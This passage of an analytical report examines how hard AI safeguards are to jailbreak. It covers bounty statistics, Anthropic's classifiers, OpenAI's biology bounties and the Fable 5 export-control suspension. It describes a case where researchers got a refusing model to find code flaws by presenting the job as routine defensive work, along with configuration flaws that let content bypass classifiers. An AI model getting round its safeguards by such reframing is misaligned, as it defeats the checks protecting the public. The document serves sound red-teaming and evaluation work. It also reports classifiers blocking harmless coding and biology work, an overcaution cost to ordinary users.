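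The institute's results also show that breaking a well-defended model can cost less than $14,200. At $520 an hour, the rate behind Anthropic's 2025 bounty, the expert's six hours on GPT-5.5 would cost about $3,100. An expert without inside access would probably take longer, but the cost would not reach $14,200 until about 27 hours. For Grok 4.5, automated search is cheaper, since its $58 cost would pay for less than seven minutes of the expert's time. A sensible attacker would use the cheaper method for each model, so a break costs no more than the cheapest method anyone has tried.

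### What expert hours mean for other attackers

The institute expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. No simple multiplier converts expert hours into novice hours, because many novices would never succeed. Most people in Anthropic's public challenge failed on every question.

Novices do much better once someone publishes a working technique. The expert who broke a system in 10 minutes was using public knowledge, and a determined beginner might have done the same in an afternoon. According to FAR.AI's announcement, a search engine turns up the building blocks of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes, though a novice would still have to combine them and test the results. The time an expert needs is therefore a better guide to when the first break will come than to how hard the defense will be to break afterward. Even with a working jailbreak,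 a novice might not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

The time experts need also varies from group to group. Successful attackers in Anthropic's later bounty reported spending an average of 27 hours, several times what the institute needed in its published tests. The defenses, rules and access were different, so this doesn't show that the institute's experts are more skilled. But a developer's estimate based on a single expert's time could easily be several times too high or too low.

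A well-funded group, such as a state or a large criminal organization, could easily afford any of the sums discussed here. Seven hours at $520 an hour is about $3,600. The group would probably have more trouble finding skilled people willing to help, and hiring more of them would not proportionally shorten the search for a jailbreak.

Money can also buy computing power, but OpenAI's experience suggests that this is a poor substitute for skill. Its automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a chip common in AI data centers. Even at an assumed dollar an hour, that would cost more than $700,000. OpenAI tried the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks based on real software flaws. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83% of the tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With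 blocking turned on, it solved 10%, and after further changes to the safeguards it solved none. The institute's experts took only a few hours to find jailbreaks that appeared to preserve the model's abilities, although they had unusually good information about the safeguards. A group with both experts and computing power might do better than with either alone, because the experts could direct the search.

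Real attackers also have to avoid getting caught. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models it tested. Someone who sent thousands of requests about chemical weapons from an ordinary account would risk losing it, and would then have to spend time getting new accounts and spreading the requests among them. Expert hours and FAR.AI's dollar figures don't include this work, so they probably understate the effort of a real attack. Methods that need many attempts require the most extra work, which gives a patient expert an advantage over a random search.

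Most attackers can choose which model to attack. FAR.AI describes an attacker who moves from one model to another until an attack works, they give up, or they attract attention. Someone seeking help with explosives or chemical weapons could skip Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and attack Grok 4.5 at a small fraction of the cost. This works only if Grok 4.5's answers are good enough to use. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant to the request, but did not directly test whether they were correct.

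## What an unbroken record shows

Anthropic's invitation-only bounty on its first Constitutional Classifiers ended after two months without a universal jailbreak. Statisticians call this a censored observation, because the test ended before the event it was meant to time. It shows that the time to break was longer than the test, but not whether the defense would have fallen the next day or lasted ten years.

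Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. If they averaged only the survival times of patients who died, the disease would look deadlier than it is. Suppose ten people each get up to 30 hours to break a classifier. One succeeds after 10 hours, another after 20, and the other eight fail after using all 30. The two successes took 15 hours on average, but the whole group spent 270 hours, or 135 hours per break. In Anthropic's later bounty, successful attackers reported an average of 27 hours, which, like the 15 hours here, leaves out everyone who failed.

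Dividing breaks by exposure properly accounts for failed attacks, as long as at least one attack succeeds. If none does, the estimated break rate is zero, which is not believable for any jailbreak defense so far. A more useful figure is the highest break rate at which a test with no breaks would not be surprising.

### The rule of three

If breaks occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour of attack, the chance that a defense survives a test of T hours unbroken is e^(−λT). To derive this, we can divide the test into n equal intervals. When n is large, the chance of a break in any one interval is about λT/n, so the chance of no break in any of them is about (1 − λT/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λT) as n grows.

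The expected number of breaks in the test is λT. A test long enough to produce one break on average still has a 37% chance of producing none.

To find the highest plausible rate, set the chance of a clean test to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05

λT = ln 20 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/T

If the true break rate were above 3/T, a test would end without a break less than 5% of the time. This makes 3/T a 95% upper bound on the break rate, known as the rule of three. The rule also works when T counts attempts instead of hours. For example, if 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a bad reaction, the true rate of bad reactions could still be as high as one in 500.

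The break rate could be anywhere between zero and 3/T, so the bound is not an estimate of it. When testers find breaks, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 for one break and 6.3 for two.

### Zero in 3,000 hours

For the invited bounty, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours based on Anthropic's headline figure of 3,000 hours, or one per 1,600 hours based on its mean estimate of 4,720 hours. Participants in the later public challenge put in more than 1,400 hours a day. The bounty alone could not rule out a rate of one per 1,000 hours, at which a crowd that size would break the defense in less than a day on average.

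The challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of work by people who passed at least one question. If the prototype in the bounty had the same break rate, its chance of surviving 3,000 hours would have been e^(−3,000/3,700), or 44%. Two equally strong defenses could therefore easily produce these two results, even though one sounds like a success and the other a failure.

If all four full passes in the challenge count as breaks, the rate becomes one per 925 hours, and the chance of 3,000 hours without a break would have been only 4%. This suggests that the prototype was stronger, which would make sense, since it refused 44% of ordinary traffic. But the bounty required a single jailbreak that worked on every question, and two of the four passes were neither universal nor borderline universal. The 4% figure also leaves out the hours of people who passed no questions. Including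 them lowers the rate to four per 10,000 hours and raises the chance to 30%.

A rate based on one event is also very uncertain. For one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, the 95% confidence interval runs from one per 660 hours to one per 146,000 hours. One per 3,700 hours is a convenient benchmark for other tests, but it is an imprecise estimate of how often testers would find universal jailbreaks in the first classifiers.

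The bounty's record was clean only for universal jailbreaks, which had to work on all ten questions. Nine reports got answers to more than six, or about one report per 520 hours at the mean estimate. Anthropic found that over 30 reports got an answer to the easiest question and only four to the hardest, so replacing the hardest question with an easier one might have ended the clean record. Anthropic also excluded the report that succeeded because of a deployment mistake. Counting it as a break of the whole system would have made the bound for 3,000 hours one break per 630 hours.

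### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic described its second-generation system, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. A probe passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that reads both sides of the conversation, which helps it catch harmful answers that look innocent without the question. In a month-long trial, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's. The system flagged only 0.05% of requests in the trial, so its record, unlike the first prototype's, did not come from blocking much of what users asked.

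People attacked this system for an estimated 1,736 hours and sent about 198,000 messages. Nobody got detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic reports one "high-risk vulnerability", its term for a jailbreak that gets detailed answers to more than five of them.

By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, a weaker bound than for the prototype because the test was shorter. At the challenge's rate of one per 3,700 hours, the new system would have had a 63% chance of a clean record, so a defense no better than the first generation would probably have passed this test. Counting by messages gives slightly stronger evidence that the new system is better. The later bounty on first-generation classifiers found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 messages, and at that rate the new system's 198,000 messages would produce none 32% of the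 time.

The absence of a universal jailbreak is poor evidence of improvement. Less serious breaks are more informative because there are more of them. Anthropic tested two intermediate designs: a single classifier that reads both the user's messages and the model's replies, and a two-stage system without a probe.

| System | Messages | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million messages | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
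|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The final system's rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per message is about a quarter of the first generation's. At the first generation's rate, the final system's 198,000 messages should have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. If the two systems were equally strong, a split of vulnerabilities at least this favorable to the final system would still occur about 15% of the time. The final system also had the least testing of the four.

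The case is stronger for the three newer designs together. They had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 messages, against 13 in 695,000 for the first generation. A gap that large in their favor would occur by chance between 4% and 5% of the time, so reading both sides of the exchange probably helped. These counts are hardly any evidence that the final system is harder to break than the two intermediate ones. At the intermediate systems' rate, 198,000 messages would produce one vulnerability or none about half the time.

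Anthropic changed the bounty before testing the last two systems. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000, gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria, and replaced four of the eight questions. The money and practice should have helped attackers, which makes the low rates more impressive. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions, so someone whose jailbreak answered six, enough to count as a high-risk vulnerability, had less reason to report it.

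Anthropic also points out that the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, longer than it took to find the first one in any of the other systems. The 30-hour figure is a single attacker's own estimate, and such times depend on how much testing each system gets.

In an automated test, combining the probe with a separate classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone, which is a reason to expect improvement. Anthropic ran the test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, all from people whose attacks had never been used in training. The probe and the classifier agreed less often than two ordinary classifiers did, so an attack that fools one is less likely to fool the other. Anthropic chose the weights for combining them on the same exchanges it used for scoring, which makes the result look better than it should, although equal weights did nearly as well. The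 attacks were also fixed, so attackers had no chance to adapt to the combination.

The second generation is probably harder to break than the first, although the unbroken record is only weak evidence of this. It is also clearly cheaper to run.

### Whether the record still stands

An unbroken record may not last, as the two-stage system without a probe shows. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 messages. At the first generation's rate, the chance of finding none was only 4%, so this record was much stronger evidence of improvement than the final system's. But experts outside the bounty broke the same system with the help of automated tools.

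Anthropic reports no such break of the final system. Its announcement says "no universal jailbreak yet discovered", and the version of the paper published at ICLR 2026 still says that no attack in the test answered all eight questions. The paper's claim is about a finished test, so later breaks can't make it false, though they could show that the system is weaker than it appeared in the test.

The UK AI Security Institute has since reported that an automated attack found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and against the classifier that screens messages to GPT-5. The jailbreaks worked on biological questions that were not used to develop them. The name "Constitutional Classifiers" covers several generations of systems, so the result does not by itself show that the final January 2026 design has been broken. But the same kind of attacker had already broken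 the two-stage system, and the 1,736 hours of bounty testing give little assurance against such attackers.

### The Fable 5 bounty

Anthropic had an even shorter record when it launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It reports in its launch post that an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 330 hours, or about one every eight weeks of full-time work by one person.

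| Test without a universal jailbreak | Clean hours | 95% upper bound on the break rate | Chance of a clean record at one break per 3,700 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifiers, invited bounty | 3,000 | One per 1,000 hours | 44% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 1,736 | One per 580 hours | 63% |
| Fable 5, external bounty | 1,000 | One per 330 hours | 76% |

The last column uses a rate from a challenge about chemical weapons, while Fable 5's launch testing was largely about cyberattacks, so the 76% is only a rough guide. Anthropic also defines a universal jailbreak strictly, as one that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards, and excludes techniques that take extra effort to adapt to each new situation. This strict definition makes a clean record less surprising.

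Outside red-teaming organizations had also found no universal jailbreak for long tasks, but the UK AI Security Institute had "made progress towards one" in a brief initial test. A count of breaks omits such progress, so a tester who was nearly finished when time ran out counts the same as one who had no idea where to start. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, a near miss by experts in a few days may matter more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing without a break.

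Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published later that month, reports a larger total of thousands of hours, which the US government, the UK institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams together spent attacking the safeguards. If this means 3,000 hours, the bound improves to one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. This bound holds only if everyone attacked the same version and used the same definition of a universal jailbreak, which is unlikely over several weeks of pre-launch testing.

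Anthropic did not claim that the record would last. In the same statement, it says that someone will likely find a universal jailbreak eventually, and that it aims to make such jailbreaks require a lot of resources and to catch them quickly. This is a reasonable reading of its evidence.

### How much testing an assurance needs

A developer can also use the rule of three to plan a test. Suppose the developer expects real attackers to spend H hours on a defense and wants to be 95% confident that they will find at most one universal jailbreak on average. The break rate must then be at most 1/H. A test of T hours that finds no universal jailbreaks gives an upper bound of 3/T, so the developer needs T = 3H, or about three hours of testing without a break for every hour of expected attack.

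Participants in Anthropic's public challenge spent over 10,000 hours on attacks in one week. Assurance against one such week would take 30,000 hours of testing without a jailbreak, which is more than a year at the invited bounty's pace of 80 hours a day. By the same ratio, the 1,000 hours of testing on Fable 5 give assurance against about 330 hours of attack. Anthropic says the model had hundreds of millions of users. If one in a million of just 100 million users spent ten hours trying to jailbreak it, together they would put in as many hours as the whole bounty.

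Even 3H hours of testing without a break give only modest assurance. If attackers find one break every H hours on average, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one in any H hours. To be 95% confident that the defense has a 90% chance of surviving H hours of attack, the developer must show that the break rate is no more than about 0.105/H, which takes about 28H hours of testing without a break. If H is 1,000, that is 28,000 hours, or six times the mean estimate for the invited bounty.

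Few developers could run a test that long before every release. They can instead reduce H by detecting persistent attackers and closing their accounts, which limits the hours those attackers can spend on the defense. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect new jailbreaks and attacks that spread over many requests. This kind of monitoring may prolong a defense's survival more than another thousand hours of bounty testing would, but outsiders can't easily measure its effect.

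### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that every hour of attack is equally likely to produce a break. That requires testers as skilled as the real attackers, hours that don't depend on one another, and a defense that doesn't change. None of these conditions holds very well, and most of the violations make a clean record look better than it should.

The most serious problem is that participants differ in skill. Suppose experts contributed 5%, or 150 hours, of a 3,000-hour test that found no breaks. Their hours alone give an upper bound of one break per 50 hours, so the test would be consistent with an expert breaking the defense in little more than a week of full-time work. The bound of one break per 1,000 hours would still be correct for a crowd with the same mix of skills, but a real attacker is a particular person or group. Anthropic acknowledges that its participants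 represented only some of the possible attackers, and that they might have found stronger attacks with better incentives, since they were eligible for payment once they reached half the detail of an unguarded answer.

Most real attackers are probably less capable than people who apply to a bounty, and they don't get the grading criteria. The bound may therefore be too pessimistic for them, at least until someone publishes a working jailbreak.

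Hours of testing also aren't independent of one another, because attackers learn. Active participants in the invited bounty spent an average of about 26 hours each, about the average time successful attackers needed in the later bounty. The one jailbreak that got all eight answers past the single exchange classifier took 100 hours. Many participants in the invited bounty may have stopped too early.

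Suppose nobody can break a certain defense in their first 25 hours, and 100 people each attack it for 30 hours without success. They spend 3,000 hours in all, but only the last five hours each, or 500 hours, could have produced a break. By the rule of three, the break rate in those later hours could be as high as one per 170 hours. A persistent attacker might therefore need only about 195 hours, including the first 25, while the usual calculation, which counts all 3,000 hours, gives 1,000.

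The defense often changes during the test as well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a cycle in which the company reproduces each reported jailbreak, adds a mitigation and tests again. OpenAI also bases its claim that GPT-6 Astra is much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol partly on a program of testing and "remediation". Fixing weaknesses during a test improves the product, but the hours before each change tested an older version. If a developer updates a classifier halfway through a 3,000-hour test with no breaks, the current version has only 1,500 hours without a break and a bound of one break per 500 hours. Adding the earlier hours would be justified only if the update could not have introduced a new weakness.

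A defense's break rate can rise even if the defense doesn't change, because attack techniques improve. Anthropic warned in its first announcement that people might develop new techniques that worked against its classifiers. A test from early 2025 that found no breaks gives an upper bound on the break rate for attackers of that time, but the same classifiers could have a much higher break rate a year later against attackers with better tools.

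The calculation also assumes that participants report every break to the developer. A participant who finds a universal jailbreak might not report it, for instance because it is worth more than the reward, and the record would remain unbroken.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

Those problems affect tests whose results are public. OpenAI's series of bounties on universal jailbreaks for biological risks could be just as informative, but its announcements contain only the terms.

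The first covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks with tools. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people to find one prompt that would get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions, starting from a new chat. It offered $25,000 to the first person to do so and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. OpenAI offered the same prizes for GPT-5 that September, but the jailbreak also had to avoid setting off its moderation system.

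The GPT-5.5 bounty was narrower. All its questions were about biology, and it covered the model only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's desktop coding application. It had no fixed prize for using several prompts, though OpenAI could pay smaller awards for partial success. When OpenAI made the program ongoing in July 2026, it applied the doubled reward to both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

| Model | Testing period | Questions | Top reward |
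|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | From July 29, 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5 | From September 16, 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 28 to July 27, 2026 | 5 | $25,000, then $50,000 from July 9 |
| GPT-5.6 | From July 2026, ongoing | Not stated in the announcement | $50,000 |

The April 28 start date comes from VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*. OpenAI selects the participants in all four programs and requires them to sign non-disclosure agreements. In the first three, the agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A winner therefore couldn't announce the win without permission, and a participant who failed couldn't say how long they had tried.

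None of the later announcements reports how an earlier bounty ended. Even in the July 2026 notice, which raised the GPT-5.5 reward during testing, OpenAI didn't mention whether anyone had won. It might have raised the reward because nobody had won and it wanted to attract more effort. It might equally have wanted further jailbreaks after someone had won, or have been matching what other companies pay.

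Treating GPT-5.5 as a censored observation that survived at least three months requires knowing that no break occurred and how much testing the defense received. The announcements provide neither fact. The three months could have included 5,000 hours of work by specialists or a few evenings of work by a handful of people. Someone could also have found a universal jailbreak on the first afternoon, and OpenAI might then have fixed it, so that the rest of the period tested a different system.

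Selective publication would make clean records more misleading. Suppose ten developers each run a 3,000-hour test on defenses that break once per 3,000 hours on average. About four of the tests will end without a break. If only those four developers publish, the public will see 12,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, and the rule of three will give an upper bound of one per 4,000 hours, which is lower than the true rate. Anyone who combines published clean records has to consider how many tests went unpublished and why.

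OpenAI may treat everything in these bounties as confidential, so its silence is not evidence that the defenses held. There is also no strong reason to assume that it is hiding bad results, because it has published others, including the universal jailbreaks that the UK institute found in every round of testing on GPT-5.6.

A company can publish counts from its tests while keeping the attacks secret. Anthropic also restricts what its participants can disclose, but it has published the number of hours and messages in its tests and how many jailbreaks passed a stated number of questions. An attacker would learn very little from these figures. If OpenAI published the number of active participants, the hours they spent, the versions they attacked and the best score out of five, outsiders could calculate a break rate for GPT-5.5, or an upper bound if nobody had succeeded.

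## From a reported break to a tested repair

A developer that learns of a jailbreak can block the reported prompt, block the technique behind it, or remove the weakness the technique exploits. Developers may call any of these a fix, but each stops different attackers and needs a different test.

Blocking the prompt stops people who copy it. The developer can test this by resending the prompt many times, since a model may refuse a message once and answer it the next. By the rule of three, 300 blocked tries in a row would give 95% confidence that the prompt gets through no more than 1% of the time. But an attacker may only have to reword the prompt, which is why FAR.AI adapted well-known attacks instead of copying them.

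A repair should also stop new prompts that use the same technique, including prompts for requests that the person who reported the jailbreak never tried. To test this, someone who hasn't seen the developer's training examples should write the new prompts. The developer also has to test harmless requests that resemble the attack, because a classifier that blocked these too would stop the technique but could make the model useless for ordinary work.

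Removing the weakness should stop a whole family of techniques. Anthropic attempted such a repair when it made its second-generation classifiers read questions and answers together. Testing this kind of repair requires adaptive attackers, to see whether someone who understands the change can exploit the same weakness another way.

Repairing the underlying cause of a jailbreak can be quick. If a mistake in a product's settings lets messages skip the classifiers, correcting the setting stops every technique that relied on the mistake. Other jailbreaks exploit an ability that the developer wants the model to have, such as repairing software, and no quick patch can remove that ability.

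In every repair, someone reports the jailbreak, and the developer reproduces it, builds a patch, retests the system and releases the new version. Attackers can use the jailbreak until the release, so the time to repair should be measured from the first report to the release date. The retest has to cover the exact version that users will get, because a change made after the retest could undo the repair.

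### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Only Fable 5's safeguards, therefore, kept ordinary users from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around some of those safeguards. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Luta Security founder Katie Moussouris, describes their paper, which Anthropic had shared with her privately. The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted, then asked Fable 5 to review it all for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they presented the job as routine defensive work. It took them several manual steps to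 turn the output into scripts that tested the patches.

Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to US officials. On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter placing both models under export controls. Anthropic needed a license to offer them abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

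Anthropic said that evening that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The lack of detail made a repair harder to start, because a developer can't reproduce a jailbreak until it knows what the jailbreak is.

On June 26, Lutnick allowed selected US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. It had been available for three days when the order took it offline for about 19 days.

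### Whether the finding justified the suspension

Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from an unnamed official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official said another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the administration. Officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. They wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which the official thought could happen within a few weeks. According to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, Lutnick relied on laws that let the government control civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

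The official named Mythos, but Anthropic describes the finding as a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. The difference may not matter much, since the danger of jailbreaking Fable 5 is that it could give anyone the abilities of Mythos 5.

Caution was arguably reasonable because, three days after the release, nobody outside Anthropic could easily tell how broadly the technique worked. If it also worked on difficult, unknown flaws, attackers could have used it against government systems before officials had time to prepare, and preventing that would justify a delay of a few weeks.

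Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor, already known and easy for other public models to find without a jailbreak. It argued that a general standard of withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. Moussouris agreed that the order was a mistake. She told Fortune (Kahn, 2026) that the technique was easy but that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts had signed an open letter against the order. It also quoted Senator Mark Warner, who questioned whether security was the real motive, given the administration's open hostility toward Anthropic.

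Others objected to the use of export controls. A letter to Lutnick that Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published on June 18 called the order a significant new use of these controls that raised questions for the whole industry. Reddie points out that the controls were designed for goods and information that cross borders, but Anthropic's model stays on its servers and customers only get access to it. He also argues that a policy requiring perfect safeguards may rule out useful frontier models.

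Anthropic later reported that even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could write the only exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. This is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers very little help. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because results on easy flaws don't show what Fable 5 would have done with hard ones. A more informative test would have checked whether the technique got Fable 5 to find flaws that otherwise only Mythos 5 could find.

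On the public evidence, the finding alone probably didn't justify withdrawing the model. The official's wish for more time to secure government systems is a stronger reason, but it applies to any widely available model with these abilities, whether or not Amazon had found a jailbreak. The government may have had evidence that it didn't publish.

### What the new classifier repaired

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to recognize the behavior described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

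This claim is about blocking a technique, not removing the underlying weakness. The strength of the evidence depends on the test prompts. If they were close copies of Amazon's, the result would be weak evidence about how the defense handles an attacker who approaches the same task differently. Anthropic published the percentage but not the number of prompts, how much they varied, or who wrote them.

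Anthropic reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Because this verdict also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon's technique had bypassed, it supports Anthropic's view that Fable 5 was well defended all along but is weak evidence that the new classifier fixed the reported problem. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so its approval presumably influenced the decision to lift them.

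The lifting of the controls is not clear evidence that the repair worked either. The official who spoke to Axios had tied the end of the lockdown to the government's own preparations, which the government could have finished by June 30 whether or not the classifier worked.

Anthropic says that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it doesn't say how many more. The classifier therefore sometimes blocks work that Anthropic wants to allow.

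Moussouris had predicted this. In her post for Luta Security, she wrote that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defense. Defenders need a model that can repair a bug, explain why the repair matters and write a test to confirm that it works. Such a test can look much like an exploit, because it has to check whether the flaw is still there. Anthropic's 99% block rate is compatible with her prediction, since a classifier can reach that rate partly by blocking defenders. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders and waste computing power.

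The classifier may also make little difference for the exact requests in Amazon's report, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The classifier matters more for harder code, on which Fable 5 could do things that Opus 4.8 can't.

How long the repair took is unclear. The order lasted 18 days, but that time included talks with the government, a review of the evidence and outside testing, and the classifier could have been ready well before June 30. In 2025, Anthropic allowed one to ten days for adjusting its classifiers. The Fable 5 dates are consistent with that range but don't confirm it.

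Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. It says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels 24 hours a day.

### OpenAI's repairs with the UK institute

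Fable 5 went through one public round of repair. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute have gone through many, mostly before release.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a collaboration with UK AISI on biology safeguards that began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week. OpenAI let the testers read its monitoring models' reasoning, turned off some defenses so the testers could attack others separately, and disabled the system that bans accounts.

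The work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, roughly one a week. Some of the institute's attacks exploited mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its products, which let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed those mistakes, which removed a weakness that many techniques could have used. It also trained its classifiers further and corrected how it enforced its policies.

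OpenAI says it used universal jailbreaks found by the institute to improve its monitors and to measure them. If it used the same jailbreaks for both, a better score would show only that the monitors now caught known attacks. The institute's later attacks are more informative. Toward the end of testing, it could still find universal jailbreaks that evaded the full system, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. The institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. The testers had gained months of experience with the system by then, so the attacks would probably have become easier if the defenses had stayed the same.

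OpenAI adds that its monitoring would probably detect and eventually ban anyone who set off so many flags. This is plausible, but the institute didn't test it, because OpenAI had turned off the bans. A real attacker might also spread the attempts over several accounts.

Conventional software flaws can be much quicker to repair. In July 2025, CAISI found two in ChatGPT agent and combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Engineers can often trace a software flaw to a particular piece of code, but they usually can't trace a model's harmful answer to one part of the model.

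In April 2026, a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying whether OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5 stopped the universal cyber jailbreak the institute had found. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside red-teaming campaigns, but that claim covers only attacks OpenAI already knew about and doesn't extend to the institute's jailbreak. The repair may well have worked, but the public has no independent confirmation that it did.

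The security vendor Penligent notes that OpenAI's pre-release repairs to GPT-5.6 addressed the specific attacks that testers had reported. The institute expected further testing to uncover similar attacks. If the institute is right, OpenAI blocked particular prompts or techniques without fully fixing the underlying weakness. The test history fits this explanation, because the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round, including those that followed a repair.

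Judging by OpenAI's own figures, the changes appear to have been mainly outside the model. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its other safeguards, it resisted long, adaptive jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. Its cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. OpenAI admits that this gets in the way of harmless users, and it lets them retry blocked requests on less capable models. An attacker needs only one technique that still gets through, so blocking ten times as much doesn't make a system ten times as hard to break.

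| Case | What the developer repaired | Outside retest |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, 2025 | Configuration, enforcement and classifiers | Repeated by the UK institute, which still found universal jailbreaks, but with more difficulty |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Several parts of the cyber safeguards | The UK institute couldn't verify the final version |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | One reported technique | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, by Anthropic's account |
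| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Specific cyber jailbreaks | Repeated by the UK institute, which expected similar jailbreaks to turn up |

### Learning from a few examples

The time needed to block a new technique depends partly on how many examples the developer needs. Researchers were already working on an approach called rapid response in 2024, which trains a defense on a few examples of a new jailbreak so that it also blocks others of the same kind. Developers can then accept that some attacks will succeed and try to limit how long each one remains useful.

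A developer can generate variations on a few examples, as Anthropic did when it trained its first classifiers, so one good report could lead to many training examples.

Developers disagree with outside testers about how practical this is. Google has said that disclosure programs aren't the right solution for jailbreaks because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reject this argument because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both could be right, since a developer could block one class quickly and still need years to remove the weakness that keeps producing new ones. But the need for long-term work is not a good reason to ignore reports, because a quick patch can protect people in the meantime.

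Anthropic recently developed a new classifier for Fable 5 after a single report. The classifier apparently stopped one technique within weeks but also caused more false alarms. This trade-off is difficult to manage with a narrow set of examples, because a classifier that learns too little from them misses reworded attacks, while one that learns too much blocks everything that looks similar.

Reducing false alarms afterward also takes work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology requests blocked, then spent several weeks consulting experts, rewriting the biology classifier's rules and retraining it. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that the update had cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. It said it had verified that the new classifier still "generally" caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but it did not report what share of harmful requests got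 through.

Any retraining, even to fix a new jailbreak, can make an old one work again. A developer should therefore keep the jailbreaks it has already fixed and run them against each new version. If one succeeds, the developer knows immediately that an earlier repair no longer works.

### How reports get delayed or lost

Developers cannot begin any of these repairs until they hear about the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in their August 2026 essay that developers' own rules often prevent them from hearing about it.

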